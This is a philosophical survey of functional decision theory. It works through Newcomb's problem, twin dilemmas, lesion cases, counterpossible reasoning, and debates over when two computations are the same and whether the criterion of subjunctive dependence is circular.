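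Once the agent has done this calculation, she is nearly certain that she will take one box, so she concludes that box B is probably full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she still shouldn't take the $1,000 in the other box as well, because to consider taking both boxes she has to set F to "two boxes" again, and in that scenario box B is probably empty. Her confidence about F's actual value doesn't change what follows from setting it to another value.

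The rule can also handle imperfect copies. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) describes an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the paper's graph, the opponent's move depends on F and on a random variable. With the payoffs from the twin dilemma, cooperating is worth 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000, and defecting is worth 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000 = $201,000.

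### Lesions and decision functions

To apply the rule to the smoking lesion, Yudkowsky and Soares have to specify how the lesion influences the act. They suppose that people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000 and everyone else values it at −$1. An agent cannot tell which goals she has. Different goals are different inputs, so there are two output nodes, and the lesion determines which of them produces her act.

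Take an agent who does have the lesion. Let p be her probability that she has it, and q her probability that the other function, the one for people without the lesion, outputs "smoke". Avoiding cancer is worth $10,000 in expectation with the lesion and $990,000 without it. She intervenes on the output for people with the lesion:

EU(smoke) = p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

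EU(refrain) = p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The intervention does not change p, so smoking is better by p × $1,000. If p is 0.2, the advantage is $200 rather than $1,000, because this function produces her act only if she has the lesion. So the rule recommends taking one box and smoking, a combination that Gibbard and Harper thought inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless advise philosophers to abandon the lesion problem, since it requires agents to choose without knowing what they want.

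Neal's lesion is harder to deal with because it affects how people reason. Soares and Levinstein discuss a case from James Joyce that raises the same difficulty. A citizen is deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so they always miss and the despot takes revenge on the country. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, and not shooting is worth 0.

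It is tempting to draw an arrow from the lesion to F. Soares and Levinstein reject this because F is the output of a fixed function on fixed inputs, and a lesion cannot alter a mathematical fact. It can only affect whether someone's brain does what F outputs. They work through one version in which people ignore F with probability y, whether or not they have the lesion. If F is "shoot", this contributes

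(1 − y) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 × (1 − y),

which is positive unless everyone ignores F. So F should be "shoot".

A similar treatment of Neal's case would imply that the agent should smoke, as Neal thinks. But this treatment applies only to someone whose reasoning computes F, and people whom Neal's lesion has turned into causal decision theorists compute a different function.

### Which of the five computations count

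The exact copy runs A's code on A's input, so its output is F and A's choice controls it. A's choice also controls the reversed copy, because the criterion requires only that the other output depend on F, not that it match F.

The predictor also counts as subjunctively dependent on the agent, although she does not quite fit the definition. Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence for systems that compute the same function, but they say that a predictor only has an accurate representation of the agent's decision function and does not literally implement it. If she proves a theorem about A, she gets A's output by a different method, much as two calculators of different designs get the same sum. Whether she computes the same function depends on what makes two computations the same.

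The forecaster does not count if his records would have been the same whatever F was. But F is the output of a function, not an event in A's hardware, so if F had been 2, every system that computed this function on this input would have output 2. If some of those systems are agents in the forecaster's records, A's choice controls part of his evidence. Soares and Levinstein also want the outputs of merely similar algorithms to vary together, and agents who resemble A in origin and behaviour may well run similar algorithms. So the distinction between the predictor and the forecaster, which looked like this criterion's main advantage, depends on an account of similarity that its defenders have not yet given.

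The calculator's sum does not count as controlled, because no arrow leads to it from F. This is the right answer, but so far we have done little to explain it. We leave out the arrow because we already think that 6288 + 1048 would still be 7336 if A had output something else.

### One algorithm, two places

Soares and Levinstein argue that an agent controls what her twin does. She controls the output of her own algorithm, since she is free to cooperate or defect. Her twin runs the same algorithm, so she also controls the output of the algorithm her twin runs.

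The inference is hard to fault. If someone controls a valve, and that valve supplies the house next door, then she controls the valve that supplies the house next door. A causal theorist should instead question the first premise. The theorist can agree that the agent is free to cooperate or defect, but say that this gives the agent control only of what her own hand does, a physical event in one place. On this view, the algorithm's output is a mathematical fact that the act merely reflects. The two sides disagree about whether an agent controls such facts, so the argument clarifies the dispute more than it settles it.

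Soares and Levinstein also try to show that the causal view is costly. In their case *Death on Olympus*, Death predicts perfectly where the agent will be and goes there to meet her. She can stay in Damascus, flee to Aleppo or climb Mount Olympus, with these payoffs:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
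| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

In every column, both cities are better than Olympus, so a causal theorist will never climb it. But Death will be wherever the agent goes, so the agent gets nothing in either city and 500 on Olympus. Setting F to each option gives these same values. Soares and Levinstein think that the right answer is more obvious here than in Newcomb's problem. Still, the structure is much the same, and someone who believes that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality can say that Death does too.

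### An impossible "if"

When A outputs 1, "if F were 2" supposes something mathematically false, so the criterion relies on counterpossibles.

Yudkowsky and Soares accuse causal theorists of a similar fault. They think that imagining the act changing while the decision function stays the same is like imagining a working calculator that displays 3159 while 6288 + 1048 remains 7336. The comparison is not entirely fair. A cosmic ray could make a calculator display 3159, and one of Lewis's small miracles could make an agent's hand move differently, without any change in mathematics. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed a version of the functional decision theory paper for a journal, gives another reply in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine that your decision function outputs one-boxing. This is possible as long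 as "your decision function" means whichever function you would then be computing.

Lewis, Robert Stalnaker and Timothy Williamson hold that every counterpossible is true, a view called *vacuism*. Squaring the circle is impossible, so a vacuist has to accept "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger", an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to show why people resist the view. Williamson argues that such sentences seem false because we judge counterfactuals by a rule of thumb that is usually reliable but fails here.

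Vacuism would ruin the rule if we read it as a formula about counterfactuals. In Newcomb's problem, let r be the agent's probability that A outputs 1. The conditional "if A output 1, the payoff would be o" is true if A outputs 1 and the payoff is o, but it is also vacuously true if A outputs 2. All four possible payoffs therefore get an extra weight of 1 − r when she evaluates one-boxing, and an extra weight of r when she evaluates two-boxing. The payoffs add up to $2,002,000, so:

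EU(one box) = r × $990,000 + (1 − r) × $2,002,000

EU(two boxes) = (1 − r) × $11,000 + r × $2,002,000

If r is 0.5, one-boxing comes to $1,496,000 and two-boxing to $1,006,500. If r is 0.9, one-boxing comes to $1,091,200 and two-boxing to $1,802,900. The weights no longer add up to 1, and an act's value is higher the less likely she is to do it.

The main alternative is to add *impossible worlds*, ways the world could not have been. Philosophers often treat them as abstract objects, such as sets of sentences. A counterpossible is then true if its "then" clause holds in all the closest worlds where its "if" clause holds, whether or not those worlds are possible. For Newcomb's problem, we want box B to be empty and 6288 + 1048 to still be 7336 in the closest world where F is 2. But in other impossible worlds where F is 2, the box is full or the sum is 7337, and adding impossible worlds gives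 us no reason to consider these further away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers who think counterpossibles can be false, including Kment, still take all those with *logically* impossible "if" clauses to be true.

Graphs avoid part of the problem, because the agent can intervene on F by setting one node and recomputing the nodes downstream. She does not have to work out everything that follows logically from F = 2, so she never derives a contradiction. But the graph needs the right arrows, and no one has a general method for finding them.

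### Is the gap only technical?

Yudkowsky and Soares admit they lack a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, but they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Agents also don't need a general theory, only answers to questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if their decision function had a different output. People are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them and taking this into account.

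The second point is stronger than the first. Mathematicians do not know whether the twin prime conjecture is false, so when they suppose that it is, the supposition may be true. This is a good model for an agent who is still undecided, but Yudkowsky and Soares also want her to consider two-boxing when she is nearly certain she won't. When mathematicians suppose something they believe to be false, such as that there is a largest prime, they usually want to derive a contradiction, and Schwarz points out that they then accept whatever follows. If supposing F = 2 works like this, it implies that box B is empty and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square.

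Soares and Fallenstein give a better example. "P = NP" is the claim that whenever a computer can check solutions to a problem quickly, it can also find them quickly. If P = NP were true, the Internet's encryption would fail, and it seems that we could still say so after someone proved P = NP false. But they add that anything follows from a falsehood, so in a purely formal sense this consequence is no better than any other. They are unsure whether there is a satisfactory general method for judging such consequences.

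Schwarz also objects that an agent who supposes that F is 2 will presumably remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that F is 1. She would then give probability 1 to the axioms and probability 0 to something they entail, which is incoherent. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by Joyce, which derives expected utility maximization from constraints on preference and belief, also applies to their theory. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes an act.

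The abstract of the 2017 version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* ends by acknowledging that a full specification of the theory needs an account of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. Levinstein and Soares (2020) omit that sentence from the abstract of the version in *The Journal of Philosophy*. They also write that evidential and causal decision theory face "counterexamples" rather than the "fatal counterexamples" of 2017. They still hold that implementations of the same function have the same results for logical reasons.

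### Supposing a different function or a different agent

Because it is hard to suppose that a function has a different output, the agent could instead suppose that she computes a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares consider FDT′, a variant of their theory that works this way. The agent goes through a list of functions, asks how well she would do if she ran each one instead of her actual function d, and copies the best one. They object that the predictor predicts the output of d, so to keep the prediction in line with her act, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like the function she is considering. This is another counterpossible.

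Schwarz, who favours causal decision theory, questions why the agent must suppose something impossible. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses a in this problem". This supposition is contingent, because there are possible agents who choose each option. Some of them may not follow functional decision theory, but Schwarz does not see why that should matter.

The objection to FDT′ does not refute this proposal in the standard cases, where it gives the verdicts that functional decision theorists want. A predictor who got her data by examining A would have had different data, and would have predicted two-boxing, if A had been a two-boxing agent. No mathematical fact has to change, because A's makeup is a physical cause of the prediction. The same is true of an exact or reversed copy that someone made from A. The calculator's sum would have been the same, and so would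 the forecaster's records, provided that A differs only in how it handles this problem. In the lesion problem, the agent can hold fixed whether she has the lesion while supposing that she is someone who smokes, so she should smoke.

The two proposals recommend different moves when the copies have no common origin. Suppose that aliens independently built A's twin, and it happens to run A's code on A's input. If A had been the kind of agent who defects, the aliens would still have built the same machine, and it would have made the same move. On Schwarz's supposition, A therefore gains $1,000 by defecting. On the functional criterion, A should cooperate, because both moves are outputs of one function. The objection to FDT′ does apply here, because the twin's move changes only if d itself has a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares used independently built calculators to argue that subjunctive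 dependence does not require a common cause, so they cannot adopt Schwarz's supposition without giving up part of their view.

Schwarz has another case in which supposing a different output seems to lead to the wrong choice. A man is certain that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's output were "don't have children", he would probably never have been born, so under the theory he should have them. If he supposes only that he himself is the kind of agent who declines, his father's choice stays the same, and he can decline and be happier. A functional decision theorist might reply that the father's beliefs and goals were probably different, in which case the father computed the function on a different input. But if they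 were the same, the theorist has to say that the son controls whether his father had children, even though the son already knows that his father did.

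## When do two computations count as the same one?

Functional decision theorists hold that the son controls his father's choice if both compute the same function on the same input. To apply this to real people and machines, they need a test for when two physical systems compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares give examples, such as their calculators, but no such test.

A mathematical function is just a pairing of inputs with outputs. Quicksort and counting sort are different algorithms because they take different steps, but both compute the function that puts a list in order. One commenter in the forum discussion *I want to review FDT are my criticisms legitimate* thinks a decision theory should recognize when two decision algorithms are equivalent in this way. A predictor would then be able to share an agent's function without running the agent's code.

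But input-output pairings leave out how a machine gets its answer, which matters for control. Suppose A outputs 1, and an engineer builds an adding machine that computes x + y + (A() − 1). Since A() − 1 is 0, the machine gives the correct sum for every pair of numbers, so it computes ordinary addition. Yet if A had output 2, this machine would display 7337 for 6288 + 1048, while the pocket calculator would still display 7336. By the counterfactual criterion, A's choice controls the machine but not the calculator, although both compute the same function. Another commenter in the same discussion similarly doubts that we can tell from input-output maps how far two agents depend on each other, and prefers to represent the agents as computations.

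### Two calculators and a minus sign

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs until someone interprets its inputs and outputs. He imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. For 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator displays 4 and the foreign one displays −4. If the sign means "negative" in the foreign land, the foreign calculator runs a different algorithm, which adds the numbers and negates the result. If the sign means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

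The same goes for a predictor who simulates the agent in full. Whether the simulation runs the agent's algorithm depends on how we read its symbols, so functional decision theory recommends one box on some readings and two boxes on others. MacAskill thinks the best response would be a theory of when physical systems perform the same computation. But most such theories match physical states with computational states, and there are usually many ways to do this, so a single system runs many algorithms at once. Some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. The economy would then be different if the algorithm had a different output, and the agent would have to consider this when choosing between one box and two.

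A commenter on MacAskill's essay replies that the two calculators are plainly isomorphic, meaning that a fixed translation turns the outputs of one into those of the other. If the agent says "two boxes" and her simulation says "deux boîtes", she should compare both taking one box with both taking two. Their differences in weight and power consumption are also irrelevant to the problem.

This reply needs some way to choose the translation, since a bad dictionary could pair "two boxes" with "une boîte". In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's equipment determines the right translation. Suppose the equipment puts the million in box B if the simulation ends in one physical state and leaves the box empty if it ends in another. The agent needs to know which of these states corresponds to her taking one box, because the payout depends on the state, whatever anyone calls it.

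The reversed copy, whose output is always the opposite of A's, illustrates this. Suppose it plays the twin dilemma against A and defects when its output is 2. A then gets nothing if it cooperates and $1,001,000 if it defects, so it should defect. If someone rewires the reversed copy to cooperate when its output is 2, the two moves will always match, and A should cooperate, for $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. The advice is the same whether we say that the reversed copy runs A's algorithm in another notation or that it runs a different algorithm. Soares and Levinstein expect two implementations of a function to give identical results, but that test is too narrow to cover this case.

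Some defenders of the theory prefer to say that the two calculators compute different functions, whatever their users take the minus sign to mean. The foreign calculator has to find the sum before negating it, so both calculators depend on addition, which is a *subfunction* of what the foreign one computes. Similarly, A's function is a subfunction of what the reversed copy computes. The choice of description doesn't matter for control. One could equally say that the ordinary calculator finds −4 and drops the sign, and a change in one display would still go with a change in the other.

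Sharing a subfunction is not enough for control, however. A machine might compute A() − A() + 6288 + 1048. It has A's function as a part, but it would display 7336 whatever A output. Control still depends on whether the final output would have been different had A's output been different, and a shared part can at most explain why it would.

Neither reply deals with the economy. Without restrictions on how a system's states are matched to a computation's steps, even very simple systems count as running almost any computation. One reasonable restriction is that the matching must also hold for inputs the system never received. The calculator would have displayed 5 if someone had pressed 2 + 3, but a table that pairs this year's prices with the steps of A's deliberation would probably fail for any other year. We could also require that someone be able to write down the matching without first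 working out A's output, because otherwise the computing happens in constructing the matching rather than in the system. These restrictions exclude most accidental matches, but it's hard to be sure they exclude all of them.

Abram Demski, who defends functional decision theory in comments on the essay, agrees that a successful account must not make the economy vary with the agent's choice, and considers this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He adds that he needs facts about which computations are running for other purposes too, such as judging whether an organism is suffering. Neal's causal argument for taking one box also needs such facts, because it assumes functionalism. The problem is therefore not unique to functional decision theory, though a causal theorist who rejects functionalism can avoid it.

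### A predictor that changes by small steps

MacAskill also objects that functional decision theory draws a sharp line where there is none. Suppose that a physical condition S, like the smoking lesion, tends to make people take one box and also tends to put money in box B. Nobody is predicting anything, so the theory recommends taking two boxes. Now suppose that another person sees from S that the agent will take one box, and puts the money in. This person is a predictor of sorts, so functional decision theorists will presumably want to take one box. It seems arbitrary that adding a person to the causal chain matters so much. MacAskill also imagines intermediate cases, in which the person only partly understands what she is doing, or S itself gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point the recommendation must switch, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could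 have this effect.

Functional decision theorists can deny that the added person makes a difference, because a clerk who checks for S and follows a rule does not compute the agent's decision function. Vaniver, another commenter on the essay, has in mind a graph in which S is upstream of the decision, so the agent does not control S and should take both boxes. She should take one box only if the other person works out how her deliberation will end from S and whatever else bears on her choice.

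There could still be a series of cases between the clerk and a full predictor. Demski and Vaniver point out that small changes can reverse a decision under any theory. Someone choosing between two hotels, for example, may switch when one raises its price by a cent. The hotels are then almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one costs about a cent. If control is all or nothing, though, the values of the options jump at some point in the series. If predictions are 99% accurate throughout, two-boxing is better by $1,000 on one side of that point, and one-boxing is better by $979,000 on the other. The hotel comparison therefore answers the objection only if dependence comes in degrees.

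Yudkowsky and Soares say that if the predictor's model is imperfect, the dependence is "weakened, but not eliminated." The case of a forecaster who has no model of the agent helps show what this could mean.

### The forecaster's records

MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people don't involve running anything like the algorithm they use to decide. The predictor might know only that the agent is Scottish, and that Scots tend to take one box while English people tend to take both. She might know how the agent acted in the past, or she might paint the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and expecting this to tempt the agent to take it. If functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes in all such cases, he argues, it loses much of its motivation, because the intuition for one-boxing didn't depend on how the predictor made her prediction.

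Several commenters would take both boxes if the predictor based its prediction on nationality. An English agent will find box B empty whatever she does, so she may as well take the $1,000. This seems right, and it agrees with Neal's verdict on his impersonal Newcomb problem. But Demski describes an intermediate case, in which a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this is connected to why one of those readers takes both boxes. If she had taken one box, perhaps the other readers would have too.

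We can apply this to the forecaster, whose records show that 99% of agents like A chose 1. Suppose that agents who would switch if A did make up ten percentage points of the total. If A had output 2, the records would have shown 89%. Whether this matters depends on how the forecaster uses them:

- If he fills box B whenever a majority chose 1, the box would still be full. A should take both boxes and gain $1,000.
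- If he fills box B by a lottery, with a chance equal to the percentage in his records, the chance would fall from 0.99 to 0.89. Taking both boxes would then cost A $100,000 in expectation and gain it $1,000, so A should take one.

Under the lottery, one-boxing is better whenever more than 0.1% of the records would switch with A, and the values change smoothly as this share grows. Under majority rule, the values jump once the share reaches 49%, because of the forecaster's rule rather than the decision theory.

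So partial dependence can remove the kind of jump MacAskill objects to, at least where there is a population to count. For a single process that slowly turns into a predictor, the degree of dependence would need another source, such as the agent's probability that the process computes her function. The share of agents who would switch with A is also hard to determine. Readers of the fairy tale probably belong in the count if they have the same reasons as A and weigh them in the same way, but probably not if the tale only gave them a liking for boxes.

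### Correlations that new code would not destroy

One participant in the online debate proposed a different definition of subjunctive dependence to handle predictors who do not model the agent. On this definition, a predictor depends on an agent to the extent that the predictor relies on correlations that would still hold if different source code were chosen for the agent.

Suppose a designer writes A's code before A meets the predictor. If the predictor knows only that 99% of brown-eyed people take one box and 99% of blue-eyed people take both, the designer can give A brown eyes and code that takes both boxes. The predictor will still fill box B, so her prediction does not depend on A. But if the predictor has watched A in earlier problems of this kind, different code would have made A behave differently in them, and she would have made a different prediction. The proposer thought this second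 predictor showed that the original definition was too narrow, because her prediction depends on A even though she doesn't know what function A computes.

A critic replied with a version in which the predictor has seen A play 100 earlier rounds and predicts one-boxing if A took one box in more than half of them. The predictor does not compute A's function, but A computed it in every earlier round and is computing it now. The original definition therefore applies to A's past and present choices, and ordinary causation connects the past choices to the prediction. A gets $1,000,000 if its procedure outputs one-boxing, because it then took one box in the earlier rounds too, and $1,000 if the procedure outputs two-boxing. The proposer conceded that he had probably been criticizing something other than Yudkowsky and Soares's definition.

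The reply works only if A treats every round alike. If A's input includes the round number or its memories of earlier rounds, its 101st choice comes from running the same procedure on a new input, which is a different computation. The critic notes that an agent can exploit this predictor by taking one box in slightly more than half of the rounds and both boxes in the rest. Box B is then full every time, and the agent's average approaches $1,000,500. This works only because taking both boxes in one round doesn't change the agent's choices in earlier rounds. So a prediction based on historical data may or may not depend on the present choice, even if the agent uses the same procedure throughout.

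The rival definition also has difficulties. It covers only predictors, although a twin need not predict anything. People do not choose their own source code, so applying the definition to them requires imagining a designer. Like Schwarz's proposal, the definition implies that a twin of A that aliens build independently does not depend on A, because giving A new code would not change the twin. New code for A would not change the readers of the fairy tale either, so the definition implies that the forecaster's records do not depend on A, even if every agent in them computed A's function.

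### The person and the procedure

Soares distinguishes the whole person, including her memories and moods, from the procedure she uses to make decisions. When she faces a simple problem, she may reduce it to a few payoffs and run a short calculation that doesn't involve most of her personality. This distinction is relevant to imperfect copies and to predictors who know only a little about her.

His example is Omicron, the little sister of Omega, the predictor in many versions of Newcomb's problem. Omicron can easily foresee that a person will take one box, but she cannot work out what he will draw on a sheet of paper, because that depends on too many details about him. Her reasoning reproduces the part of him that decides between one box and two, but not the whole person. By this account, his choice of boxes controls her prediction, while his choice of drawing controls nothing in her head.

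Soares prefers to say that the procedure controls the prediction, rather than that he does. Suppose someone uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the answer. Later, someone else tests whether 1331 is prime and repeats that division as one step. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation determined the bet, and Soares regards himself as a longer calculation that contains the decision procedure. One can reply that the procedure is part of him, so he controls whatever it controls. This disagreement matters little for a criterion that applies to choices rather than persons. It matters more that we can describe the same choice as the output of a whole brain or of a small procedure within it, and that far more things in the world compute the small procedure than compute the whole brain.

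Yudkowsky and Soares's formula uses a very detailed description, because the input includes all of the agent's observations. Suppose her twin is an exact copy except that she remembers seeing a blue wall this morning and the twin remembers a red one. Their inputs differ, so the formula gives their outputs separate nodes, as it does for people with and without the lesion. If the agent intervenes only on her own node, she will hold her twin's move fixed and defect. The twin will do the same, and each will get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

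Soares's distinction suggests how to avoid this. If both agents disregard the wall before deciding, they give the same simplified problem to the same procedure, so the graph should have one node for that procedure's output, with arrows to both moves. Whether the memory of the wall affects an agent's choice is a fact about her, so the single node is more than a convenient description. For example, in a game that Yudkowsky and Soares mention for another purpose, someone keeps a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy. Fiona always loses, and so does a near-copy with one extra memory, unless the memory makes her choose differently.

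Partial agreement is harder to handle. One participant in the forum discussion objects that functional decision theory doesn't account for functions that are correlated but not equivalent, and another suggests treating this as uncertainty about whether they are equivalent. That helps an agent who doesn't know whether her twin ignores the wall, but not one who knows that another procedure agrees with hers on 99 problems out of 100 and doesn't know which problem is the exception. She knows the two are not equivalent, and she can't infer from their record of agreement whether the other output would change if hers did.

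People who merely reason alike share even less. Soares considers two people playing a stag hunt, a game in which each can catch a hare alone, but catching a more valuable stag takes both. If both recognize the game and do the same short calculation, that calculation governs both their moves. But if each has to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus if the pictures match, they probably won't match, because each drawing depends on details that the other person lacks. Soares also grants that the choice of someone still undecided between decision theories depends on much more about her, including her personality and the arguments she has just heard. Newcomb's problem may therefore be a poor example of control between strangers, because many people who think about it are undecided.

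Even in a simple game, a player may follow the shared calculation as far as "cooperate" and then reason further that, since the other player will cooperate, she should defect. Soares holds that no one can overrule their own decision procedure, because whatever makes the final selection is the procedure. On this view, her choice is the output of the longer calculation, and it controls the other player's move only if he takes the extra step too. If he has read the same books on decision theory, that is weak evidence about whether he will.

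## Is the counterfactual criterion circular?

Attempts to say when two computations are the same kept returning to one question: would the other output have been different if A's had been? One can object that we can't answer this without first deciding what A's choice controls:

1. A's choice controls a computation C if C's output would have been different had A's output been different.
2. To work out what C would have output, we must decide which facts to hold fixed when we suppose that A's output is different, and which to let vary.
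3. We should let C's output vary only if it depends on A's output in the way that amounts to control.
4. So we must know whether A's choice controls C before we can apply the criterion to C.

In the twin dilemma, the result depends on the second step. Suppose A and its exact copy both cooperate, and A receives $1,000,000. If we hold the copy's move fixed, A would have received $1,001,000 by defecting, so it should defect. If we let the copy's move vary with A's, A would have received only $1,000 by defecting, so it should cooperate. A functional decision theorist lets the copy's move vary because she thinks A controls it, while someone who thinks A doesn't control it will hold it fixed. Both can apply the criterion correctly, and each will end up with the view she started with about whether A controls the copy's move.

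The objection conflates three charges. The first is that the definition of control is circular. The second is that functional decision theory needs a graph of what depends on what, but takes it as an input without explaining it. The third is the broadest: in *$1000 USD prize*, Chris Leong (2022) argues that people can understand counterfactuals only if they already reason with them.

### A circular definition

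The counterfactual criterion explains control without mentioning it, so it is circular only if we also use control to explain "would". Philosophers have analysed counterfactuals and related notions in either order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lange analyses laws of nature in terms of counterfactuals, while Maudlin analyses counterfactuals in terms of laws and Kment in terms of explanations. Any of these analyses could be informative, but no one can accept both Lange's and Maudlin's as complete without circularity.

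Suppose you decline to bet on a coin, and it lands heads. Many people would say that you would have won if you had bet on heads. To get this result, some philosophers hold later chance events fixed unless the event described in the "if" clause causes them, and so use causation to evaluate a counterfactual. In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes (2024) prefers not to use causation this way, but she notes that she could do so without circularity, because she does not analyse causation in terms of counterfactuals.

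Functional decision theorists could try to avoid circularity in a similar way, by drawing an arrow from A's output to every system that computes A's function. But sharing a function is not the right test, as the example of the adding machine with A() in its formula showed. The pocket calculator computes the same function, but A's choice doesn't control it. If functional decision theorists exclude the calculator by appealing to what would have happened, their definition is circular. Otherwise they have to treat the arrows as basic, which avoids the circularity but leaves them open to the second charge.

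### The graph as an input

A criterion can be useful even if it takes some facts about dependence for granted. Some philosophers define causation by interventions: X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Intervention is itself a causal notion, so this definition doesn't reduce causation to anything else, but it can still be informative. Suppose a doctor tosses a coin to decide which patients take a drug. To treat the toss as an intervention, she has to assume that it doesn't affect recovery except through the drug. She doesn't have to know beforehand whether the drug works, and she can learn that from the trial.

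The functional rule is informative in the same way about anything further along the graph. If the graph has an arrow from F, the output of the agent's decision function, to the prediction and another from the prediction to box B, the agent can work out how the contents of the box vary with F. But whether the choice controls the copy's move depends only on whether we drew an arrow from F to that move, so here the rule adds nothing to what we put into the graph.

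An experiment can't tell us whether to draw the arrow either. The doctor can randomize who takes the drug, but nobody can randomize what a fixed procedure outputs on a fixed input. If a coin decides A's act, the act no longer shows the value of F, which stays the same. If experimenters ran A and its copy on thousands of other inputs and the two always agreed, that would be excellent evidence that they run the same procedure, but a causal decision theorist who defects against her twin already accepts that they do.

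### Is causal decision theory in the same position?

Causal decision theorists also need to know what depends on what. Lewis's formula averages over dependency hypotheses, so it takes dependence as an input as explicitly as the functional rule does. If the laws are deterministic, a causal theorist must also decide whether to hold the past, the laws or both fixed.

Even when the causal facts are not in dispute, an intervention gives a definite answer only once we know which variable to set. Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, points out that an agent who uses interventions to evaluate her own choice has to decide which variable represents that choice, and describes three plausible options.

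The agent can set her act, her "innards" (the physical circuitry between her senses and her actions) or the output of the algorithm she runs. The choice affects what she should do. In the table, the predictor scans the agent's brain, and someone makes the copied twin from the agent while she already has the innards in question:

| Variable that the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Copied twin | Independently built twin |
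|---|---|---|---|
| Her act | Take both boxes | Defect | Defect |
| Her innards | Take one box | Cooperate | Defect |
| Her algorithm's output | Take one box | Cooperate | Cooperate |

An agent who treats her innards as the variable she sets reasons that one-boxing innards would have led the scanner to fill the box. But her innards would have had no effect on a twin that aliens built without ever meeting her, so only an agent who sets her algorithm's output cooperates with that twin. Whichever variable an agent sets, she has to treat it as independent of everything except its effects.

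The second row is awkward for causal decision theorists because every arrow in its graph is an ordinary physical cause, yet the agent takes one box. So they can't defend two-boxing just by saying that their arrows are physical and can be tested by experiment. They also need a reason to set the act instead of the innards. The natural reason is that the agent is now choosing an act, while her innards were already in place when the predictor scanned them. A functional decision theorist will reply that the agent is now choosing an output. Both rely on a view about what is up to the agent, which the criterion of control was supposed to determine.

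Causal decision theory still has an advantage, because its defenders can often test their arrows by experiment once they have settled on the act. Functional decision theorists can't test the arrows that lead directly from F.

### Control and evidence

Fernandes gives a more general reason to think that judgements about control come first. She distinguishes two uses of counterfactuals, one of which is to reason about what an event would be evidence for. For example, if your friend Clare had failed to meet you at the café, she would probably have had some mishap on the way, and you would soon have had a text explaining it. To evaluate a counterfactual like this, Fernandes goes back to the latest time at which Clare was about as likely to arrive as not. She holds the history up to then fixed and asks what would be probable given that Clare didn't arrive.

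The same method can mislead in its other use, which is to work out what an agent controls. Suppose you decide to swat if and only if there was a fly in front of you a moment earlier. Just now there was one, and you decided to swat. On Fernandes's method, if you hadn't decided to swat, there would have been no fly. That inference is sound, but nobody would refrain from swatting to bring it about that there had been no fly.

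Fernandes concludes that no single method can serve both purposes. For control, a method must exclude such dependence of the past on the present, because people do not control the past. The judgement about control therefore guides the choice of method. Fernandes doesn't derive control from counterfactuals. She prefers to define it by what an agent's decision can make more probable, given the agent's evidence, while the agent deliberates reasonably.

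The functional criterion handles the fly correctly. You have seen the fly, so it is part of the input to your decision function, and it stays where it is when we set the output for that input to "don't swat". But functional decision theorists can't exclude all dependence of the past on the present, because they want A to control a copy that made its move yesterday. They have to let the copy's move vary while they hold the fly and the lesion fixed. If they justify this difference by saying that A controls the copy and not the fly, the criterion again depends on a prior judgement about control.

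### Leong's prize

Leong offered $1,000 in January 2022 for the best post about the idea that counterfactuals make sense only from within a counterfactual perspective. His own argument for the idea begins by rejecting as absurd Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours. He infers that counterfactuals are at least partly a human construction, which could be true in two ways:

- They may be an unavoidable part of how people make sense of the world. People can then study them only by using them and describing what they notice.
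- They may be a tool that people happened to adopt. To justify the tool, people imagine adopting various ways of thinking and judge that this one would be useful in many circumstances. They are then using counterfactuals twice, once for the ways of thinking and once for the circumstances.

In a footnote, Leong considers the objection that a practice may have to justify itself and still be intelligible from the outside. He replies that someone without the concept could manipulate the right symbols but wouldn't understand what she was doing, and that even her instructions would take the form "if you are given this string, do that". This reply is not convincing, because a conditional instruction may concern only the strings that actually arrive, rather than anything contrary to fact.

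The first inference is also unjustified. Many philosophers who reject Lewis's concrete worlds accept possible worlds as abstract objects, and they need not think that people make up the truth about them.

Even if Leong is right, not much follows for the twin dilemma. No one can explain the word "not" without using logic, yet people can still show that an argument is invalid. Similarly, causal and functional decision theorists both reason with counterfactuals. They disagree about which counterfactuals to use for the copy, and the fact that neither can avoid counterfactual reasoning does not favour either side.

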